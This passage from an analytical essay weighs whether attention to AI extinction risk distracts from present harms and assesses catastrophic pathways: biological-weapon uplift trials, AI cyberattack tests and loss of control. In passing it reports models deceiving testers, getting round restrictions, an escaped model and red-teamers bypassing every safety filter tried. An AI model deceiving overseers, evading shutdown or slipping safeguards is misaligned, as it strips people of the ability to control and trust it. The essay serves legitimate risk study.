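| Existential risks, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

Even if every article on existential risk had replaced one about a present harm, the loss would have been about one article in fourteen. That upper limit depends on the sample, and Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had identified, because of paywalls and dead links. They used GPT-4o to sort the impacts, and in a check of 1,060 summaries it put 14.6% in a plainly wrong category. Mistakes on that scale are unlikely to explain why societal risks appeared seven times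 as often as existential ones.

However, many of the "societal" risks are not present harms. A quarter of all the articles mentioned economic risks, including possible future job losses. A count of articles gives a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph on page 20, and an average over almost three years doesn't show the burst of interest in extinction in the spring of 2023. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) also finds that journalists concentrate on tangible effects on society, and that misinformation is more prominent in the news than in research papers on AI risk. Both analyses came out before the warnings of September 2026, so the share of coverage about extinction may be higher now.

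For the 2023 burst, Swoboda and colleagues rely on indicators that Grunewald, who works on AI governance, collected later that year. Google searches for critics such as Gebru and Bender, and for organisations that work on present harms, generally held steady or rose during and after the burst. The critics also gained followers on X at least as fast as before, and a few gained many at once.

Grunewald also built a simple statistical model of the searches. When searches for existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much they normally vary), searches for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. For most other topics the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The model assumes that no other news affected both kinds of search, which is hard to believe because AI was constantly in the news that year. The evidence is weak,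 as Grunewald admits, but it counts against a general loss of interest in present harms.

### Money and researchers

Grunewald's figures on funding show no sudden drop either. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, nearly four times as much per year. It also increased its annual support for Gebru's research institute. In November 2023 ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms and related problems. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the surge in talk of extinction.

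Both sides have since received more money. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* describes a programme, announced by ten foundations in October 2025, to spend $500 million over five years. The programme aims to protect democracy and workers, but it also covers education and the arts, so not all of the money will go to reducing harm. By May 2026 it had announced its first $18 million in grants, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI grants $18 million to advance people-centered AI*.

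Funding for AI safety, the field that includes most work on existential risk, seems to be growing faster. Longview, which advises large donors, directed more than $60 million to it in 2025, over twice as much as in 2024. *AI safety funder bulletin* also notes that a total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of the year to $266 million in June. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that 86% of about $34 million from another donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, went to AI. These figures cover only some donors and count different things, so adding them up would not give the budget of one side.

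Whether such growth is a distraction depends on whether the word means that present harms receive a smaller share of funding or that money is diverted from them. Suppose donors spend $40 million on present harms and $60 million on catastrophic ones, and three years later they spend $100 million and $400 million. Funding for work on present harms has more than doubled, although its share has fallen from 40% to 20%. If the additional money for catastrophes came from people who would otherwise have bought art or funded malaria research, none of it was diverted from the victims of AI. Funding totals alone cannot show diversion. A critic would need to find donors who stopped supporting work on, say, police face recognition because they had become worried about superintelligence.

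Talk of existential risk could also divert researchers' time from present harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found 2,874 papers on safety, 2,959 on ethics (mostly present harms such as bias) and 609 that mixed the two. So safety research had not displaced ethics research at these conferences, although the count leaves out preprints, which safety researchers often use. "Safety" also includes much ordinary engineering, such as making models cope with unfamiliar data, so the number of papers about extinction must be smaller.

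More than 80% of the measured collaborations were between members of the same camp. This is some evidence that talk of existential risk doesn't draw researchers away from present harms, since a specialist in employment law who has never worked with safety researchers is unlikely to spend next year studying superintelligence. But it doesn't show which field new students would have chosen if nobody had been talking about extinction.

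### Law

Grunewald's main example of policy was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which came after months of talk about extinction and still dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses. Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference that year. (Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023 is better evidence for the distraction argument. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. This division of labour is reasonable if somebody does handle them.

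Swoboda and colleagues also cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. The distraction argument predicts the opposite. A year later he signed SB 53, which regulates catastrophic risk. His record is therefore no longer evidence that politicians avoid laws about future dangers, but it shows that the same politician can sign laws on both present harms and future dangers.

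### The EU's postponement

The European Union's 2026 amendment of the AI Act appears to be the strongest evidence for the distraction argument. Lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but left the duties on the most advanced models on schedule. One would expect this if fear of catastrophe draws lawmakers away from present harms.

But there are other explanations. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, lists missing technical standards among the official reasons for the delay. The European Commission asked two European standards bodies to write them in May 2023, the same month as the extinction statement. The bodies missed their April 2025 deadline and then another in August. The first standard came out only in October 2026, after lawmakers had postponed the rules.

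A critic could reply that the most advanced models have no harmonised standards either, and that the Commission has not requested any. Missing standards alone therefore do not explain the different treatment. The duties on those models could go ahead because developers had the Code of Practice to follow. The Act provided for such a code, and the code's drafters were writing for a few companies with similar products. A single code for hiring software, police databases and medical devices would have been much harder to write.

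The critic might say that officials put more effort into the Code because they feared catastrophe. That may be true, but the sequence of events does not establish it. Better evidence would be a record of the Commission moving staff from one task to the other, or of lawmakers saying that extinction was more urgent than hiring. Pressure from businesses that wanted more time would also explain the delay.

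Two further facts count against the argument. Lawmakers used the same amendment to ban AI systems for making sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, which are immediate harms. They adopted it months before the September 2026 warnings, so those warnings cannot have caused the delay, although the 2023 debate might have contributed.

The dispute over fundamental rights in the Code is a better example for the critics. The Code's drafters considered loss of control and risks to rights at the same time, and they gave loss of control priority over some present harms, whether or not fear of catastrophe was the reason.

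### Whether the two concerns compete

Some people who fear catastrophe complain, conversely, that arguments about present harms get in the way of preventing extinction. They say, for example, that American officials now associate the word "safety" with disputes about bias and stop listening when they hear it. Newsom's 2024 veto of a bill on catastrophic risks is a more concrete example. He rejected it partly because it focused on the largest models and overlooked the risks from smaller, specialised ones that might do as much damage. But he also said that the bill could burden California's companies and hold back innovation, and he might have vetoed it for those reasons alone.

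The evidence that talk of immediate harms distracts from existential risk is at least as weak as the evidence for the original complaint. Hoes and Gilardi tested only whether talk of extinction reduces worry about immediate harms, so their result doesn't show that the reverse is false too.

A third possibility is that the two concerns reinforce each other. In the first of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction also made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harm, though the effect was weaker in the third experiment. Narayanan, who ranks bias and inequality above catastrophic risks, wrote after the study came out that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He had worried about rival campaigns as well as individual opinions. But he said that since Biden's order, safety and ethics campaigners had often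 benefited from each other's work, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

AI safety and AI ethics could probably benefit more from each other's work. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used an AI model to classify 3,555 papers from the two fields and found that 95.4% did not engage substantially with the other field. Only 32 papers were openly hostile, so mutual neglect is far more common in research than the public quarrel suggests. Yet both fields work on transparency, reproducibility, and weak oversight of AI companies. A method that reveals why a model rejected a job applicant might also help reveal whether a model is deceiving its testers.

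Cooperation does not remove every conflict. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that removing biased and abusive text from training data could reduce present harms but, on some views of existential risk, do nothing to prevent extinction. A company with six engineers to spare would have to choose between cleaning the data and testing whether its model resists being shut down.

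## What makes a catastrophic pathway credible

Before that company assigns its six engineers, it has to decide how seriously to take a model that resists being shut down. The case for worrying about such a model is usually a story in which an AI system gains some ability, people misuse it or lose control of it, and a disaster follows. Such stories are easy to make up, and no one can prepare for all of them.

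### Conceivable, possible, plausible, probable

People use four words loosely in this debate, though each claims more than the one before it.

| Word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceivable | Someone can describe it without contradiction | An AI writes a sentence that kills everyone who reads it |
| Possible | No law of nature or known fact rules it out | An AI agent that books flights ends up running a country |
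| Plausible | There is some evidence for each step, and no known obstacle clearly blocks it | Criminals use AI to shut down a hospital network for a week |
| Probable | It is more likely than not | Criminals use AI to write fraudulent emails next year |

A catastrophic pathway is credible if it is at least plausible, even if it is not probable. A family is right to buy a smoke alarm even though their house will probably not burn down this year. Some people who fear catastrophe assume that a disaster is plausible because they can describe it in vivid detail, while some sceptics show that a disaster is improbable and then treat it as impossible.

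### Five tests for a pathway

A pathway is credible enough to deserve serious money and effort if it passes five tests:

1. Whoever proposes it names every step.
2. Each step has evidence of its own.
3. The story takes account of existing defences.
4. The steps lead to harm on the scale claimed.
5. Some observation would count against it.

One hypothetical warning is that AI agents could kill ten million people by poisoning their drinking water. In this scenario, water companies let agents control the chemicals added to the water. An agent adds a deadly dose, by mistake or because an attacker told it to. The dose gets past the alarms, people drink the water before anyone notices, and the same thing happens in many other cities.

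Evidence that agents can run a waterworks supports only the first step of this pathway. If the pumps are too small to deliver a deadly dose, the poisoning fails however capable the agent is. If each waterworks serves 200,000 people and a tenth of them die, killing ten million would also take 500 successful poisonings, and people in other cities would stop drinking tap water after the first few.

Forecasters give much lower probabilities for larger harms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June, the median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median was 5% by 2050, even if AI progresses rapidly. Evidence for the smaller event therefore only weakly supports a pathway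 to the larger one.

Defences also make a large difference. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations only continue what they do now. They gave only five that high a chance if organisations also take practical, cost-effective precautions.

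The fifth test excludes stories that fit any evidence. Someone may call a model dangerous if it misbehaves in an experiment, and say it is hiding its intentions if it behaves well. Such deception is possible, but a person who believes in it should be able to say what an honest model would do differently. Otherwise, no experiment could reassure them.

Someone who fears superintelligence might object to the first test because a superintelligence might kill people in a way that nobody can foresee, just as an amateur can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without being able to name the winning moves. But the amateur can be sure because grandmasters have beaten amateurs countless times, and greater skill doesn't guarantee a win in every game. At noughts and crosses, even a perfect player cannot beat a child who knows how to force a draw. The claim that wiping out humanity is more like chess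 is a step in the story, and it needs evidence like any other step.

A pathway can fail a test and still be real. HIV, for example, spread for decades before anyone could have described how it would kill millions. A pathway that fails one or two of the tests may still justify research, but it is a poor basis for expensive restrictions.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is a well-known attempt to name every step in a path to catastrophe. Carlsmith, who then worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, considered only one kind of catastrophe, in which AI systems with the wrong goals take power from people. He split it into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gave each a probability.

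| Premise | Probability if the earlier premises are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build, at a reasonable cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how power works | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
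| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This goes so far that almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid because each one assumes that the earlier premises are true. For example, the 40% for the fifth premise is the chance that humanity loses power if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith compares that damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is terrible but far short of humanity losing power.

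He found the third premise especially hard to judge. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances, but perhaps not so difficult to build one that is safe in the situations it actually meets. He gave the fourth premise a 35% chance of being false, largely because he expected smaller accidents to happen first and serve as a warning.

In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. He had never trusted the exact figure. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his own best guess varied between 1% and 10% with his mood.

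Companies now sell agents that plan and act, so a person in 2026 could reasonably assign much higher probabilities to the first two premises. Treating both as certain and leaving the other four unchanged gives an overall probability of 9.9%, so progress in AI can at most roughly double Carlsmith's original estimate through these two premises. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether such systems would seek power and whether people could stop them.

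His argument does well on four of the five tests. He names the steps and the scale, allows for people's efforts to correct the problem, and chose 2070 partly so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims proved true. The argument does worst on the second test, because in 2021 the later premises rested mainly on reasoning about systems that did not exist. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches his premises to narrower claims, such as that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can look for evidence on such claims without first settling the whole argument.

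### How splitting a story changes the total

Splitting a story into steps can make almost anything look unlikely. In 1961 a sceptic could have divided the plan to land people on the Moon into ten steps, given each a seemingly generous 70% chance, and concluded that the chance of success was under 3%. But 70% was too low for the later steps. Engineers who had managed the first nine would have been far better than the sceptic expected, so the tenth should have had a much higher probability.

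The number of steps also affects the estimate, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. If every step gets 90%, a pathway with ten steps has a 35% chance of happening, one with twenty has 12% and one with thirty has 4%. Critics call this the "multiple stage fallacy".

Carlsmith knew of the problem and tried a version with only three premises, which he put at 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, close to his first answer. He admitted that this was a weak check because he had grown used to thinking in six steps. He also noted that a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false. A laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. His figure is therefore a lower limit even for this one kind of catastrophe, and he would have added a percentage point or two.

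Counting pathways has the opposite effect to counting steps. If three independent pathways each have a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.059, or 5.9%.

With ten such pathways it is 18%. A critic who refutes one story has therefore not shown that the total danger is small.

This calculation is as easy to abuse as the other. A person could list engineered smallpox, engineered influenza and engineered plague as three pathways at 2% each, although all three depend on whether an amateur with an AI model can do difficult laboratory work. If either all three would work or none would, the combined probability is 2%, not 5.9%.

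The estimate also depends on whether one breaks safety or disaster into steps. Suppose safety requires that researchers find a way to control advanced AI, that every major company uses it, and that nobody steals an uncontrolled model. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of all three is 51%, which makes disaster look almost as likely as not. Someone with the same general outlook who lists the steps to disaster instead may put its chance at 5%. It is a good idea to do the calculation both ways and distrust the answer if the results are far apart.

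### What the published numbers measure

AI researchers often call their estimate of the chance of catastrophe their "p(doom)". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects several. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20% and Amodei at 10% to 25%. Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton gave 10% to 20% but told CNN that anyone who produces such numbers is making "a wild guess". The figures are also not directly comparable, because some of these people mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

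In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which it asked the same questions of 169 subject experts and "superforecasters", people who have done unusually well at predicting events such as elections and wars. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 was slow, and a 10% chance if it was rapid.

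The MIT figures look far more alarming, but "catastrophic" there could mean a million deaths, $100 billion of damage, or harm such as the collapse of privacy. Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $160 billion, would qualify. A simple check on the total is to assume 18 independent risks, each with a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. The chance of at least one catastrophe would then be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The risks surely overlap, so the true total would be lower. Still, anyone who quotes the 10% should say which kind of catastrophe they mean.

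### The case against using them

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base restrictions on any of these numbers:

1. A government that limits people's freedom because of a probability must be able to justify the probability to them.
2. There are three ways to justify one: similar events in the past, a reliable theory of how the event comes about, or the forecaster's record.
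3. None of the three works for existential risk from AI.
4. So governments should not restrict AI on the basis of such probabilities.

Forecasters have tried comparisons with past events such as the extinction of animals, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps to show whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Deaths that AI has already caused are no better a guide. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend based on them would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that this estimate would cover only present technology.

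Astronomers can use physical theory and observations of thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often a huge one will occur, even though nobody has ever watched one. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by comparing computers with the brain, but these estimates rest on large assumptions and don't address whether people could control the AI.

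A forecaster's good track record also provides almost no evidence of how well they judge very rare events. Suppose two forecasters always give exactly the right probability, except that one never goes below 1%. He would rate a one-in-a-million danger 10,000 times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

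They also suspect the published estimates are too high, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it. Carlsmith similarly says that the people he talks to most about the subject are "heavily" selected for being worried.

Later evidence supports their point about records. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasters' accuracy on them with their views on existential risk. The correlation was close to zero, meaning that the most accurate short-term forecasters were about as worried as the rest.

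The same results weaken another of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, that anyone who does use these estimates should prefer the superforecasters' lower ones. The superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, but the superforecasters did worse on AI. On four measures of AI progress, they gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, while the experts gave them 24.6%. The superforecasters also gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. This removes a reason to trust their lower estimates, though underestimating progress in mathematics is not the same as underestimating the chance of extinction.

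### Why forecasters still disagree

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for the causes of their disagreement. Over that time the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

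Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Different expectations for the next few years explain little of it. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was independent testers concluding that AI could survive on its own outside the laboratory, including by evading attempts to shut it down. They expected that learning whether this happened would narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points.

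The deeper disagreement was about how the world works. The sceptics' starting point was that the world usually changes slowly, and they doubted that even a very advanced AI could easily kill everyone. The worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived, and was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

The two groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would severely harm humanity in the next thousand years, such as through a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics put the chance at 30% and the worried group at 40%. So part of the dispute is about how soon the harm would come and how complete it would be.

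More recent surveys show that forecasters do respond to evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked a different panel to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. In nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. Both groups now expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, but they could agree on its importance and still disagree completely about extinction.

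### Deciding without good numbers

The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments have to decide anyway. A president who must judge whether a hostile country is bluffing has no record of identical crises to consult. Carlsmith argues that people's actions often express "bets" about the future even when they make no forecast, and leaving AI unrestricted is such a bet.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make an uncertain prediction when they write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can forecast such things. They replied that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. This is a reasonable argument against a ban on downloadable models, which would affect millions of people, but a much less persuasive one against requiring five rich companies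 to test their models before release.

A decision rarely needs an exact probability. Suppose an inspection programme costs €1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster that costs €1 trillion. On average, the programme is worth the money if the chance of disaster without it is above 0.2%. Forecasters who put that chance at 1%, 5% and 20% can all support the programme without settling their differences. If their estimates range from 0.001% to 5%, they fall on both sides of the threshold, and the forecasters would do better to argue about the individual steps in the pathway.

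### Would people stop it in time?

Some sceptics think the exact probability hardly matters because people would have many chances to prevent the disaster. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument. In outline it is as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after several things had happened. People would have to build it, lose control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it reach weapons of mass destruction, and fail to switch it off.
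2. At each of these checkpoints, people could step in.
3. So people can prevent the catastrophe.

The psychologist Steven Pinker's version is the shortest: if a doomsday computer would be dangerous, "don't build one". The researcher Blake Richards and his co-authors argue that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, and would want to preserve them as people preserve the plants that make their oxygen. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he considered AI an existential risk himself, mainly because of misuse.)

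Swoboda and colleagues think the later checkpoints would fail because a superintelligence could earn money on the financial markets, persuade or impersonate people, hack into weapons systems, and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. They find the first checkpoint more promising, but it works only if developers recognise a dangerous system before finishing it and then all agree to stop. Developers have often been surprised by what their models could do, and no leading company joined the six-month pause that the 2023 letter proposed.

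A sceptic can answer that Swoboda and colleagues rely too heavily on the definition of superintelligence when they infer that such a system would find a way past each obstacle. Intelligence alone does not keep a power station running. An AI that killed its engineers would need robots to replace them, and whether it could get those robots is a factual question that a definition cannot settle.

The sceptic can also point to recent evidence that companies and governments do sometimes step in. Anthropic at first chose not to release its Mythos model. On 12 June 2026 the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, though only after their release. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

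How much protection the checkpoints give depends on whether they could all fail for the same reason. With five checkpoints and a 50% chance of stopping the AI at each, it gets past all of them only 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that the AI can deceive the people at every checkpoint. The chance that it gets through is then

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5⁵ = 0.225, or 22.5%.

Adding more checkpoints of the same kind would barely help, because the 20% would remain. The argument is strongest when the checkpoints differ in kind, such as a test by outside experts, a physical limit on access to machinery, and a law that lets a regulator halt a release. Even then, the conclusion is only that people can prevent a catastrophe, not that they will. People have failed to prevent many past disasters that they could have prevented.

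### Would fixing human failings be enough?

The other argument that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct starts from the people around the AI:

1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness, greed, malice or poor regulation.
2. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the danger.
3. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence.

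The escape of OpenAI's model to Hugging Face fits this picture well. If Melanie Mitchell is right that the company was careless, fixing the problem doesn't require a theory of superintelligence.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt the first premise because several careful teams might each publish results that are harmless alone but dangerous when somebody combines them. A defender can reply that combining them without checking is also a failing. But if every possible accident counts as a human failing, the premise is also true of bridges and medicines, and it doesn't help anyone decide what to fix.

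Swoboda and colleagues also object to the step from the third premise to the conclusion. Knowing which failings matter most requires studying how they could lead to disaster. An engineer who has never considered that a model might copy itself to outside servers will not think to guard against it. Some failings may also be impossible to fix. Hinton and LeCun, both leading experts, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong, which suggests that humanity may be poor at judging it. Swoboda and colleagues add that humanity may not get a second attempt with superintelligence.

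The defender's best answer is to give up the claim about all possible risks and argue more modestly that better security, honest incident reports and protection for whistleblowers should be funded first, because they would help against a careless company, a terrorist or a rogue AI. The defender can also reply that the lack of a second attempt matters only if a superintelligence could do what people fear, which is in dispute.

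This version is persuasive, but it does not support the original conclusion that superintelligence scenarios need little funding. A fire brigade can spend most of its budget on smoke alarms and hoses and still pay a few people to study how a chemical plant might explode, and their findings may change which hoses it buys.

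## The evidence for particular catastrophic pathways

Three catastrophic pathways now have enough research behind them to justify applying the five tests of credibility. In the first, someone makes a biological weapon with the help of AI. In the second, attackers use AI to shut down computer systems that people's lives depend on. In the third, people lose control of the AI.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on all three pathways. More than 100 experts contributed, including advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report covers evidence published before December 2025, so some of its statements about what AI cannot do are already out of date. It uses "systemic" in yet another sense, for risks that come from the widespread use of AI, such as job losses. None of the three pathways is systemic by that definition,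 because the report classifies weapons and cyberattacks as malicious use and loss of control as a malfunction.

The table sorts the steps in each pathway by the evidence for them. A step is observed if somebody has documented it in the world or in a realistic test. It is inferred if it is a reasonable conclusion from tests of something similar, and conjecture if it rests on argument alone.

| Pathway | Observed | Inferred | Conjecture |
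|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapon | Models help novices answer hard questions in biology | Models make novices somewhat more likely to succeed in a laboratory | A novice gets hold of everything needed, makes a dangerous virus and starts a pandemic |
| Cyberattack | Models find flaws in real software and break into simulated company networks | Criminals with such models could break into many organisations at once | The attacks stop essential services for long enough to kill very large numbers of people |
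| Loss of control | Models get round restrictions, and in experiments some have deceived their testers | More capable models will be harder to catch | A model escapes for good and gains enough power to threaten humanity |

### Biological weapons

On written tests, AI models do better than most specialists at some of the biology that matters for weapons. In one study cited by Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. But making a weapon also requires applying that knowledge, so researchers run "uplift studies", which compare people who have an AI model with similar people who have only the internet. Because making real weapons would be illegal and unethical, the participants work on harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones.

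Two uplift studies from February 2026 seem to contradict each other. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

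*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a real laboratory. The study recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants came in for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025 and worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus, with a harmless virus as the product. Nobody showed them how to do the work. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

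The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Almost nobody did.

| Completed the three central tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Prediction by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

Nine successes are too few to show much. The result is consistent with anything from AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters to multiplying them by 2.6. The separate tasks are more informative. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, though the difference just misses statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the statistical range still includes the possibility of no effect. The AI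 group also got further through the intermediate steps.

The two studies are compatible, because knowing what to do in a laboratory is different from being able to do it. Both groups in Hong and colleagues' study rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. The models also gave many wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, which a novice is unlikely to notice.

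The trial could overstate or understate the risk. It left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. But it used models from mid-2025, and a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks or might already have some training. Experts still disagree about whether AI helps novices or skilled people more. Trained scientists have used a specialised biology model to design a heavily modified virus, although it infects bacteria, not people.

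AI companies acted before the question was settled. In 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and one version of GPT-5 as "high capability" in biology, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter rules than any of its earlier models. Both companies said they had no definitive evidence that the models were dangerous but could not rule it out. Google DeepMind added protections after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered one of its early warnings. These protections are mostly filters that check users' questions and the model's answers.

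The filters have improved, but people still get past them. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, reports that the time testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, but that they still bypassed every system they tried. In Zhang's study, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information that could be put to dangerous use, despite the safeguards. Filters also do little on downloadable models, because users can remove them. One survey of 375 specialised biology tools found that only 3% had any safeguards.

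An attacker with good information would still need equipment, controlled materials and laboratory work that succeeds, and the result would have to spread. Suppose an amateur has a 20% chance of getting correct instructions, a 10% chance of obtaining what they call for, a 5% chance of making it work and a 10% chance that it then causes a large outbreak. The chance of all four is

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

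If AI raises the first figure to 80%, the total becomes four in 10,000. If it also makes the laboratory work 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the total is 5.6 in 10,000. The remaining barriers keep the danger small, but they do not stop AI from multiplying it.

This pathway passes most of the tests. Its steps are clear, a pandemic could do harm on the scale claimed, and trials can produce evidence against it. The Boston trial counted against the larger claims, since it makes more than a 2.6-fold improvement at a typical task unlikely. Known defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and watching for unusual outbreaks, work against the later steps whether or not the attacker used AI. The pathway's main weakness is the evidence for those later steps, which will probably not improve because nobody can ethically ask novices to make a dangerous virus.

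### Cyberattacks

Hacking is easier to study, because researchers can build a copy of a company's network and let a model attack it. Progress since 2025 has been very fast. That year, one AI system placed in the top 3% of a hacking contest for school pupils but failed every challenge in a professional one. In another contest, a system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. One AI developer reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of a break-in. Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out alone from start to finish, but events in July 2026 made that statement out of date.

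Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests whether advanced AI models can attack simulated networks of increasing difficulty. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network with stronger security and no planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in.

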